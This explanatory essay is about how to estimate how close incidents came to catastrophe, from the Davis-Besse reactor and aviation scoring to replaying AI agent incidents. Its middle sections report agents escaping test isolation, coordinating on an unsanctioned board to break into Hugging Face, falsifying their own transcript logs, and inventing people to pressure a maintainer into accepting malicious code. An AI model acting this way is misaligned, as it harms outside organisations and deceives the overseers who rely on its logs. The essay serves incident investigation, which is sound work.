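In February 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found cracks in three nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. During repairs one nozzle came loose, and workers found that corrosion had made a cavity in the lid. Over about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres), only the stainless steel lining held back the reactor's coolant. The crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years, according to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005).

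That autumn the owner found two more problems. Debris and unsuitable coatings inside the building could have blocked the emergency sump, from which pumps draw water to keep cooling the core after a leak. The debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps.

The lid never broke, so the NRC had to estimate how likely it had been to break during the year before the cavity's discovery. Experts judged how large the cavity might have been a year earlier, and analysts combined this with estimates of how fast it grew to simulate many possible cavities. They treated even its size at discovery as uncertain. If the corrosion had been slightly faster, the lid might have broken.

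The total increase in the probability of core damage was 0.006, or about one in 170, and most of it came from one causal chain. The analysts put the chance of a large leak during the year at 0.03, compared with 0.000005 for a plant in normal condition. They gave the sump a 0.2 chance of failing after such a leak, and put the chance that cooling would then not recover at 0.8. Multiplying 0.03, 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.0048. Smaller leaks account for most of the rest, and for those the analysts assumed the high-pressure pumps would fail, because tests had shown that debris would ruin them.

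The three problems were much more dangerous together than apart. The analysts' estimate was about 0.0006 for the damaged lid alone, about 0.000001 for the sump alone and about 0.000003 for the pumps alone. These add up to only a tenth of the combined figure. The damaged lid made a leak much more likely, and the plant would have needed the sump and the pumps if there was a leak. For this reason, NRC analysts search a plant's other reports for failures that overlapped in time. A reviewer of an AI incident should do the same, because a log that nobody was reading may matter little until a model misbehaves.

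The analysis also shows that an accepted input can be badly wrong. The NRC's standard models put the probability of a blocked sump at 0.00005, a figure from a 1989 study of another plant. By the time of the Davis-Besse analysis, newer research suggested that the probability after a large leak from the lid was between 0.01 and 0.1, at least 200 times higher, even without counting the plant's extra debris. The old figure had attracted little attention because it was so low that blocked sumps hardly affected the results.

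The NRC could not calculate a proper margin of error for its result, so it varied the inputs. Most of the results were between 0.002 and 0.03, and it considered one result of 0.04 unrealistic. So even for a machine with detailed drawings and decades of operating data, reasonable assumptions gave results that differed by up to a factor of about 15.

### Barriers that fail together

Reviewers without a plant model can still use the method's basic arithmetic. Suppose three barriers remained after an incident, and their chances of failing were 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.001.

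Now suppose there is also a 0.01 chance of something that disables all three barriers at once, such as a power cut. The catastrophe then happens if the power fails (0.01), or if it stays on and the barriers all fail separately (0.99 × 0.001). The total is about 0.011, eleven times the original answer, although each barrier on its own is nearly as reliable as before. A fourth barrier with a 0.1 chance of failing would hardly help if it needed the same power supply. It would cut the estimate that assumes independent failures to 0.0001, but the estimate that includes power cuts would stay just above 0.01.

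Engineers call it common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason, and the NRC handbook has strict rules about it. When one of two identical generators fails, analysts raise the estimated chance that the other would have failed for the same reason. Plant owners sometimes object that they tested the other generator and it worked. Under the handbook, a successful test doesn't count as evidence that the danger was absent. A joint failure is unlikely even after the adjustment, so the test would probably succeed whether or not the generators share a weakness.

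The NRC's models generally cover shared causes of failure among identical parts within one system, but not among similar parts in different systems. According to the handbook, this omission makes the risk look lower than it is. The gap is a particular concern for reviewers of AI incidents. A former senior American official told CNN, according to Știrile ProTV, that the government's in-house AI tools are mostly commercial products with cosmetic changes. If so, an official who checked one chatbot's answer with another tool might get the same wrong answer and take it as independent confirmation.

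In the ship case, the officials apparently examined the report themselves, which is a more independent check. But some causes of error could have affected both the analyst and the officials. Wartime haste makes people less careful at every stage, and everyone who read the report saw the same trusted format.

### Scoring aviation events

Airlines receive thousands of safety reports and have no model of every possible flight, so they need a quicker method. In 2010 the Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group published one based on two questions: what the most credible outcome would have been, and how effective the remaining barriers were. ICAO later used much the same questions in its test for serious incidents.

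The answers are used to look up a score in a grid. When the most credible outcome is the loss of an aircraft or several deaths, the event scores 50 if the remaining barriers were effective, 102 if they were limited, 500 if they were minimal and 2,500 if only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. Less serious outcomes score lower, and an event that might have caused minor injuries scores at most 100. Airlines can add up the scores of many events to see where risk is concentrated.

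Two careful assessors could agree on every fact of the near-collision at Austin and still give it scores that differ fivefold, depending on how they rate the co-pilot's glimpse of the other jet. An assessor who considers looking out of the window a weak barrier would choose 500, while one who considers the glimpse lucky would choose 2,500.

The European Risk Classification Scheme, which European Union law has required aviation authorities to use since 2023, relies less on overall impressions. An assessor chooses the most likely type of accident and rates how many people it could have killed, expressing the rating as a letter. The assessor then records whether each of eight fixed barriers stopped the event, remained available or failed. The barriers have different weights. For example, the design of the aircraft has more weight than a late recovery by the crew. The weights are used to calculate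 a number for how close the event came to an accident.

Neither scheme produces a probability. An event that scores 500 isn't known to be ten times as likely to end in disaster as one that scores 50, although the numbers are meant to be roughly in proportion. An assessor can also overlook ways in which the barriers depend on each other.

The "most credible outcome" rule creates a different difficulty for claims about war. An assessor who applied it to the ship would probably choose a diplomatic crisis, or perhaps a few deaths during the boarding, and would never consider the chance of war. That would be reasonable for an airline deciding which of a thousand reports to read first, but it doesn't help a reviewer judge a claim about the worst case.

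### Searching for worse outcomes

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, starts from the worst case. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), he used psychology's distinction between upward counterfactuals, in which things go better than they did, and downward counterfactuals, in which they go worse. After an incident, people mostly ask how it could have been avoided. Woo argued that they should also search for worse versions of it, because many disasters that surprised people resembled earlier events that had ended more mildly.

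To search for worse outcomes, an analyst starts with a real event and lists the details that could easily have been different, such as the time, the place, the weather or somebody's decision. The analyst changes one detail to make the outcome worse, then another, for as long as the story remains plausible. For the underpowered take-off from Belfast, the analyst could move the mistake to an airport with houses past the runway, then assume a full aircraft on a hot day. For hurricanes and earthquakes, modellers can also simulate thousands of versions of a past event to estimate the probability of worse outcomes.

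*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) proposes something similar for AI. The observatory would first record actual AI incidents, sorted by whether people caused them deliberately and whether the danger arose before or after deployment. Analysts would then look for the worst plausible versions of those incidents and use them to plan policy. To keep the number manageable, they would concentrate on versions above an agreed level of harm, such as those in which people die.

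Aliman and colleagues discuss a failed coup in Gabon that came partly from a false belief that a genuine video of the president was a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI. An obvious downward counterfactual is that the coup succeeded or led to a civil war. To estimate how likely either outcome was, an analyst would need to know how strong the plotters were, and knowledge of AI would help little with that.

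The search quickly turns up ways the ship incident could have gone worse. The officials might have looked again only after the boarding team was on deck. The ship's crew might have resisted. China has kept naval patrols in the Gulf of Aden since 2008, so a Chinese warship might have been nearby.

The most useful scenario to consider may be a smaller catastrophe that was much more likely than the war with China. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. If a chatbot wrongly identified a building as a weapons store, the military might bomb it before anyone could search it. Such a strike could kill many people without any decision by a foreign government.

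This method finds only the changes the analyst thinks to look for, and only those that would have made the outcome worse. In the ship case, some changes would have led to a better outcome, for example if the analyst's supervisor had asked where the claim about the cargo came from. A list of worse versions also doesn't show how likely they were, and a long list may reflect only the analyst's imagination. The search is therefore best used to find causal chains, whose probabilities the reviewer then has to estimate another way.

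### An estimate for the ship

The simplest path from the ship to a war has three uncertain steps: the boarding goes ahead, violence follows, and the violence leads to war. Here "violence" means that someone is shot at or killed, and "war" still uses the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. The estimate starts when the boarding team was preparing and the officials had not yet rechecked the report.

Nobody has measured any of the inputs in the following table. They illustrate what a reader would have to believe to reach each answer.

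| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boarding goes ahead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Violence follows the boarding | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| War follows the violence | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| All three happen | 0.00002 (1 in 50,000) | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 0.024 (about 1 in 42) |

The input for the boarding depends mainly on the late check. Officials familiar with the military's AI systems told CNN that there was no single standard for checking the systems' output, Hindustan Times reports, which is a reason not to assume that somebody was bound to catch the error. But a commander could have cancelled the operation for other reasons, such as bad weather or a change of priorities. Under the failure memory approach, a reviewer still gives the check a chance of failing, even though it succeeded. If the reviewer instead asks what would have happened without the check, and assumes that nothing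 else would have stopped the boarding, the first input becomes 1 and the middle answer doubles to 0.002.

Even the high inputs don't support the claim that the report "almost started a war", if "almost" means that war was likely, because they put the chance of war below 3%. But the middle estimate of one in 1,000 equals the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor, and a war between two nuclear powers could be far worse than a damaged reactor. If the middle inputs are roughly right, war was very unlikely, but the risk was still much too high to accept for the sake of a faster intelligence report.

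The high estimate is 1,200 times the low one. Uncertainty about the boarding contributes only a factor of 4, compared with 15 for violence and 20 for war. This limits how much an official investigation could narrow the range. Even if an inspector general established that the boarding had exactly a 0.5 chance of going ahead, the estimates would still range from 0.00005 to 0.015, a 300-fold difference.

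The full range is somewhat exaggerated, because it assumes that a reviewer is wrong in the same direction three times. If the errors were unrelated, a more typical spread would be about 70-fold. But they may well be related, since someone who underestimates how angrily Beijing would have responded will probably set both the violence and the war inputs too low.

The inputs also have to be conditional on the earlier steps. The chance of violence should be for a boarding that had gone ahead on false intelligence, with a team expecting to find nuclear components. That team might have been more nervous than one searching for smuggled oil. Similarly, the chance of war should be for a clash during the war with Iran, when American forces were already fighting in the region. Inputs taken from quieter times would probably be too low.

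A single chain also leaves out other routes to war. China might have responded to a peaceful boarding by seizing an American ship, and that might have started the fighting. If the chance of war after a peaceful boarding were 0.001, this route would add 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.00045, and raise the middle answer by nearly half. Missing routes can matter much more. At Davis-Besse, the NRC also calculated the risk from the cracked nozzles alone, which would have been the obvious concern before anyone found the cavity. That risk was 0.00005 for the year, less than a hundredth of the full figure.

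The war input has a deeper problem, because no established model predicts decisions of this kind. The Davis-Besse analysis does include probabilities of human error, such as a 0.06 chance that operators would fail to start a rapid cooldown after a medium-sized leak. Such numbers are uncertain, but they describe trained people who follow a procedure and are all trying to prevent the accident. A government deciding whether to retaliate has no such procedure, and some of its members may want the conflict to grow. Its decision also depends on what it expects the other side to do next. The figure of 0.02 therefore has much weaker support than the sump or pump figures in an engineering analysis, even though it looks like them.

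### Checking the estimate against real boardings

A reviewer can compare the inputs with a reference class, a set of similar past events used to estimate a frequency. The obvious reference class is other ships that American forces stopped, or had inspected, because of suspicions about cargo to or from China.

The closest match is the *Yinhe*, the ship that US officials wrongly accused in 1993. American ships and aircraft followed it, and it waited at sea for about three weeks before Saudi and American personnel inspected it in a Saudi port. The Chinese government was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The match is imperfect because China agreed to the inspection, whereas the 2026 plan was for an armed boarding.

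In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the previous month as it sailed from China to Iran. They seized cargo with possible military uses and let the ship continue. Later in December, US forces boarded the *Centuries*, a Panama-flagged tanker taking Venezuelan oil to China, and Beijing condemned the seizure as a breach of international law. Neither boarding is known to have led to violence.

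These three peaceful cases are weak evidence against the high input for violence. Three peaceful cases in a row would occur about 34% of the time if the true chance of violence were 0.3, and about 94% of the time if it were 0.02. The evidence therefore favours the low input by a little less than three to one.

The result changes if the reference class includes the two tanker operations from 2026, which had no clear link to China. The January boarding was apparently peaceful, but in June an American aircraft opened fire. The class would then contain one violent case in five, a record about four times as likely with the high input as with the low one. Whether the June case belongs in the class is debatable, because a Chinese captain might have heeded the warnings that the tanker's crew ignored.

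The blockade of Iran should provide better data, since many ships in the region have a Chinese owner, crew or cargo. A reviewer with access to American naval records could count every boarding of such a ship in 2026. That would be much better than collecting cases from news reports, which usually make boardings look more violent than they are because a boarding in which someone dies is far more likely to be reported than an uneventful search.

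The record is even thinner for the last step. Two well-known incidents involved American forces and Chinese deaths, and neither caused a war. One was the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The other was a collision near Hainan in 2001 between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, which killed the Chinese pilot and led China to hold the American crew for 11 days. But even if each such incident had a 10% chance of leading to war, there would be an 81% chance that neither of the two did, so these cases give a reviewer little help in choosing between the high input and the low one. To be 95% confident from frequencies alone that the chance is below 1%, a reviewer would need about 300 comparable incidents without a war. There have been far fewer, so the war input has to rest mainly on the judgement of people who study how the two governments behave in a crisis.

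## Rerunning AI incidents to measure what could have happened

Investigators can often rerun an AI system on the material it was given during an incident, which they can't do with the people or governments involved. In the ship case, an investigator with the analyst's chat log could give the same chatbot the same material a thousand times and count how often it reported nuclear components.

A replay means running an AI system again from the state it was in during an incident, to see how often it acts the same way or worse. Repetition is useful because a model's output is normally partly random, so the same starting point can lead to many sequences of actions besides the one that occurred in the incident.

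Replays are most valuable for AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser and take many steps without a person approving each one. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations. Their reviews contain some measurements of what could have happened and many more inferences.

### The records a replay needs

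An investigator can only restore a state that somebody recorded. The following list draws on *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025).

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | A later version may behave differently |
| All prompts, and outside material such as web pages | The model must start with everything it had read |
| Temperature and random seeds | Temperature sets how random the output is, and a seed helps to reproduce one particular run |
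| The software around the model, with its logs | It passes text between the model and its tools, and may filter some of it |
| The state of each tool before, during and after | An agent acts differently if a file, a password or a shopping cart has changed |
| The model's written reasoning and its actions | Investigators use them to choose a starting point and check the replay against the original |

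Developers don't keep such records forever. Ezell and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They recommended that developers similarly keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. The length of that period matters because people may take months to recognise an incident. At OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May 2026, but the company did not connect its agents to a break-in at another company until 20 July. Under a 30-day limit, the earliest messages would have been deleted by then.

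### Designing the runs

The investigator should begin by rerunning the incident with nothing changed. If the agent never repeats its behaviour in 300 runs, either the incident was rare or the replay left out something important.

The investigator can then change one condition. Suppose an agent submitted malicious code to a software project and a person rejected it. The investigator can't tell from the incident what the agent would have done if the code had been accepted. In a simulated copy of the project, the investigator can have the person accept the code and watch whether the agent goes on to exploit it.

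Investigators should decide what counts as a worse outcome before they start, because anyone who searches hundreds of transcripts for something alarming will probably find it. A simple scale might distinguish runs in which the agent stays within its task, tries to go outside it and fails, affects an outside system, or causes damage that is hard to reverse.

The number of runs needed to see an outcome depends on how rare it is. If an agent does something in 1% of runs, 100 runs have a 63% chance of including at least one case, and 300 runs have a 95% chance. For something that happens once in 1,000 runs, an investigator would need about 3,000 runs to have the same 95% chance. Catastrophes should be much rarer than that, so replays will seldom produce one directly.

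Dividing the causal chain into steps reduces the number of runs needed to estimate how often a rare outcome happens. If three steps each happen 10% of the time, the whole chain happens about once in 1,000 attempts, but 100 runs from the start of each step, or 300 in total, would give a rough estimate for all three. The later runs have to start from states that agents reached, because an invented state could make the next step too easy or too hard.

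Someone has to read what the agents did as well as count the outcomes. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models can succeed at a task equally often even though one is more prone to disruptive actions, and that software bugs can distort the results.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and had got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that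 about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories, so this was not a near miss for Hugging Face. But it could have been worse. For example, the agents altered private source code and proposed the change. The change never went into a release, but if it had, it might have affected Hugging Face's users.

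In its own technical report, OpenAI made three main claims about what would have happened under other conditions. All of them are upward counterfactuals.

The claim about the agents' instructions comes closest to a replay. OpenAI had run the agents with short, generic instructions and without the safety measures in its commercial products. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model a commercial product's instructions and surrounding software could cut that rate by more than 99%.

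That is a large effect, but OpenAI gave neither the original rate nor the number of runs. If the original rate was 50%, about 600 runs without a single case would support a new rate below 0.5%. If it was 5%, supporting the same hundredfold reduction would take about 6,000 such runs. OpenAI also didn't name the model. By 25 July it had stopped running the research model that did most of the damage, so the result may come from a different one.

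If each agent had been a hundred times less likely to join in, a break-in would not have been exactly a hundred times less likely, because the agents shared their discoveries. If 7 had joined in instead of 700, they might never have found each other, or one might have found a way in alone.

OpenAI also gave records of the incident to a reviewing model, which customers can use to check an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. This is good evidence about the actions the agents took, but an agent might have tried something else after an early refusal. Only a live replay with the reviewing model switched on could show what the agent would have done next.

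The remaining claim is that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff would still have had to act on the alert. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, staff took it offline and repaired the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed two days later, and the break-in followed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed this rule, an earlier alert would probably have prevented the break-in, but replaying the agents cannot show whether staff would have followed it.

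The outside investigators did not measure whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. They also couldn't run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers had no access to it.

Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it also restricts access to the best evidence about what else the model might have done. Ezell and colleagues suggested that developers give investigators secure access on the developers' premises. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so a supervised replay there seems feasible in principle.

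One reader of the LessWrong edition of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in accident investigations. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its team had worried, while drafting the report, about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. Aviation investigators don't have this worry because airlines can't refuse an investigation.

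Even without a replay, the incident provides some frequencies, because many copies of the same models were in similar positions. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. This suggests that it didn't depend on one unusual agent. But the 533 agents were not independent, since they read each other's requests. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

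Agents can also falsify the records that a replay depends on. METR's team found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements may be true if graders and investigators used different records. But an investigator who trusts a false entry would start the replay from a state that never existed, so developers should keep a copy of the logs where agents can't reach it.

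### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) has the clearest numbers. In July, the institute ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

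Repeated runs of a test give the same kind of evidence as a replay, although AISI did not design these runs as one. Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate, calculated with the Wilson method, is about 4.5% to 14.4%, or from about one run in 22 to one in seven.

No malicious code got into the project in any of the runs. When something never happens in a series of independent runs, statisticians estimate the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of runs, which here gives about 2.5%. The runs therefore can't rule out a success rate of one in 40 under the same conditions, and at that rate 1,000 runs would produce about 25 successes.

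The average also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside its task, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, with a range of about 11% to 35%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%, with a range of roughly 0.5% to 15%). The other five models had no cases in a combined 44 runs. For Mythos 5 alone, the highest plausible rate for an outcome that never happened is about 7%, compared with 2.5% for all the runs together.

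These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they were not, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. If this sharing meant that the 122 runs gave only as much information as 61 independent ones, the range for the overall rate would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%, and the upper limit on the rate of an outcome that never occurred would double to about 5%. A proper replay would reset everything the agents could reach before each run. The investigator could then add the messages back to measure their effect.

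A replay would also have to preserve AISI's mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions implied that the agent had to go beyond the exercise's intended scope to solve it. An investigator who corrected the error before rerunning the test would be measuring a different situation. Comparing both versions would be useful, because AISI found that the error didn't fully explain the behaviour, as some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

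### How reliable is a maintainer?

In July, the maintainer was the last barrier between the agent and the project's code. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A claim that the July incident was a near-catastrophe takes the agent's attempt as given, so the conditional probability starts with the chance that the maintainer would have approved the code, and one refusal is little evidence of how large that chance was.

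The best-known failure of this barrier involved XZ Utils, a free data-compression program used in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to the project. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that the project's overworked maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and put a backdoor, a hidden way in, into two versions released in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March while investigating why some logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the main stable versions that most servers use.

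The XZ case shows that invented people can wear down a real maintainer, as AISI's agent tried to do. But the human attackers had years, while the agents in AISI's test were active for four days. A patient attacker can also become the person who approves the code, so that the maintainer's review no longer protects users. Freund later caught the bad code in XZ Utils, though nobody could have counted on an engineer investigating a half-second delay. Bad code in AISI's case would also have had to go unnoticed until people installed it, so the maintainer was not necessarily the last barrier to widespread harm.

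No one can calculate a failure rate from XZ Utils, which is famous because the barrier failed and somebody noticed. Maintainers routinely reject bad code without making the news, and nobody can count the backdoors that remain hidden. In a case Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, a malicious package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems belonging to other people, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The agent had used a public index of Python software, where packages normally appear without a person approving each one. The count of 15 is an observed fact, but any claim about the damage a more harmful package could have done on those systems is an inference.

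The number of attempts also matters. If maintainers refuse malicious code 95% of the time, a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, but 20 independent attempts on different projects have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. A person might need years to make 20 attempts as careful as the one on XZ Utils, while a developer can run 20 copies of an agent at once.

Investigators can't replay the maintainer's decision, because the maintainer now knows the code was malicious and would recognise it. They could ask other maintainers to review similar code, but reviewers who know they are in an experiment will probably be more careful than usual, and testing them in secret can provoke a backlash. In 2021 the Linux kernel project banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. An estimate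 of what could have happened will therefore usually combine a measured rate for the agent with a rate based on judgement for the people around it, and investigators should report the two separately.

### Tests that differ from ordinary use

OpenAI and AISI both switched off safeguards to measure the most the models could do. AISI noted that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. Its 8.2% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary customers, whose agents work with filters on and usually on easier tasks. It is more relevant to laboratories and trusted testers, who run models with reduced safeguards. Repeating the same runs with the safeguards restored can show part of how the figure would differ for ordinary customers.

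It is harder to tell whether an agent treated its situation as real. AISI could not establish when its agents realised they were acting on the real world, or how far they treated the exercise as fiction, and called the evidence mixed. If the agents mistook real people for characters in a test, they might behave better in ordinary use. But a model may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case a replay would understate the danger. Investigators can compare runs in which an agent's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

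This problem is worse with newer models. A model trained after the summer of 2026 may have learned from news reports about the incidents involving Hugging Face and the maintainer who refused the code, and could recognise a replay of either. The version involved in an incident could not have read about it beforehand, so a developer that retires that version should keep a secure copy for reruns.

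## How experts' causal beliefs affect their judgement

A replay can measure how often an AI agent tries to attack an outsider, but not how a government or an overworked software maintainer would have responded. A reviewer has to rely on experts for those steps in the causal chain. Experts have beliefs about what causes wars and accidents, and a claim that a catastrophe nearly happened can threaten or support those beliefs.

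Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who proposed the six tests for counterfactuals with Aaron Belkin, also studied how causal beliefs affect the judgement of experts on world politics. He focused on close-call counterfactuals, claims that a small change would have led to a very different outcome. Experts with a firm theory tended to dismiss close calls that conflicted with it. Experts who tried harder to imagine other outcomes risked judging too many of them likely.

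### "I was not almost wrong"

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock surveyed experts on world politics. He measured how strongly they believed in general theories, then gave them counterfactuals that conflicted with those theories.

One of the theories was neorealist balancing, which holds that when one state threatens to become too powerful, other states join forces against it. If this is a reliable law, Hitler's Germany was bound to lose the Second World War. Someone who believes this should be uncomfortable with the claim that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain in 1940 if Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations. Another counterfactual was that the Soviet Union would have collapsed if the German army had made better use of local hatred of Stalin.

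The experts rated how far they agreed that the antecedent was possible, that it would have had the stated effect, and that this effect would have changed history substantially. An expert can reject a counterfactual by disputing any of these three claims. The arguments in this table illustrate these objections and don't come from the experts' answers.

| Line of defence | Battle of Britain | The Chinese ship |
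|---|---|---|
| The antecedent could not have changed | Hitler was bound to attack London once British planes had bombed Berlin | Somebody was bound to recheck the report before a boarding |
| The change would not have had that effect | The British would have moved their fighters out of range and fought on | China would have protested, but nobody would have opened fire |
| Events would have returned to course | The Soviet Union and the United States would still have defeated Germany | After a clash at sea, both governments would have stopped short of war |

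Experts committed to a theory used all three defences more than other experts did. They most often argued that events would have returned to their original course, and least often denied that the antecedent was possible.

American politics shows a similar pattern. Tetlock (2015) pointed out in *Edge Master Class 2015* that liberals and conservatives agree that Ronald Reagan was almost assassinated in 1981 and that Hitler could easily have died in the trenches of the First World War, but disagree about what would have followed. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to answer "probably", and liberals "probably not". The answers matched political ideology so closely that the question could have been used in a test of ideology.

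The most popular defence, that events would have returned to course, is also the hardest for a reviewer to check. A reviewer can often settle from records whether the antecedent could have changed, and past cases give some evidence about its immediate effect. But an expert has to rely almost entirely on theory to judge whether events would have returned to course, for example whether a clash at sea would have led to war.

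In further studies, reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that experts who were strongly committed to a covering law were more likely to reject close calls that implied history could easily have gone another way. A covering law is a general rule used to explain particular events, as a physicist uses the law of gravity to explain why a cup fell.

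So were experts with a strong need for closure, meaning that they like to reach a firm explanation quickly and then keep it. That preference isn't evidence about Hitler's chances, so if it predicts which counterfactuals people reject, their judgements probably depend on more than the historical evidence.

### "I was almost right"

The second study in Tetlock's 1998 paper was about failed forecasts. He had asked experts to predict political events, and he returned to them when the outcomes were known. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher.

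Many forecasters who were wrong said they had almost been right. Those who were wrong about the Soviet Union tended to argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, and that their forecasts would have come true if it had. Those who were wrong about South Africa said that the country happened to have two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, and that their forecasts could easily have come true without these two men.

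Tetlock also asked the experts to rate, on a nine-point scale, how sound their understanding of the basic political forces had been. Experts whose forecasts had failed rated their understanding almost as highly as those whose forecasts had come true. Depending on the subject, the average rating was between 6.3 and 7.1 among those who had been wrong, and between 6.5 and 7.6 among those who had been right.

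Experts with a strong need for closure were the most likely to use close calls in this way, and also the most likely to reject close calls that threatened their theories. Both habits protect existing beliefs, but they rest on opposite views of history. Saying that Germany would have lost whatever Göring did assumes that history is stable, while saying that a few hours in Moscow decided the Soviet Union's future assumes that it is fragile. Both claims could be correct, because some periods are more stable than others. But an expert who always calls history stable or fragile according to which suits their theory has made that theory almost impossible to refute.

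Tetlock listed other ways to defend a failed forecast in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, first published in 1999. Forecasters might say that the conditions for their prediction were never met, that an unexpected event interfered, or that the outcome was merely late. They might also say that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to count against a theory. Each can be a fair point, and Tetlock warned against assuming they were all excuses. But the experts who had been most confident beforehand used the most defences. Experts who didn't defend their forecasts lowered their confidence afterwards, while those who defended them strongly tended not to.

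For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much each expert should lower their confidence in their own view if the outcome counted against it.

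Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory. She says an outcome has a 20% chance if the theory is right and an 80% chance if the rival theory is right. If the outcome happens, her confidence should fall to 50%, because 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 are equal.

Tetlock took the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain many things with one big idea, while foxes use many smaller ideas and trust none of them completely. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% as much as they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, according to a summary of the book *Expert Political Judgment*. In the example, a typical fox would end up about 62% confident in the theory and a typical hedgehog about 74%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident when they should have become less confident.

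Experience can make this worse. Tetlock reported that John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, had observed that analysts new to the subject were the quickest to recognise East Germany's collapse, and veterans were the slowest. Tetlock compared this with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, in which a blurred picture gradually came into focus. People who watched from the blurriest stage were worse at recognising the picture than people who started partway through, because they had already formed wrong guesses. Similarly, a reviewer who followed the ship story from its first headlines could have more false impressions to correct than one who started with CNN's original article.

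### How imagining a catastrophe makes it seem more likely

If firm theories make experts too quick to dismiss close calls, asking them to imagine how things could have gone differently might help. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tried this with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a thirteen-day confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

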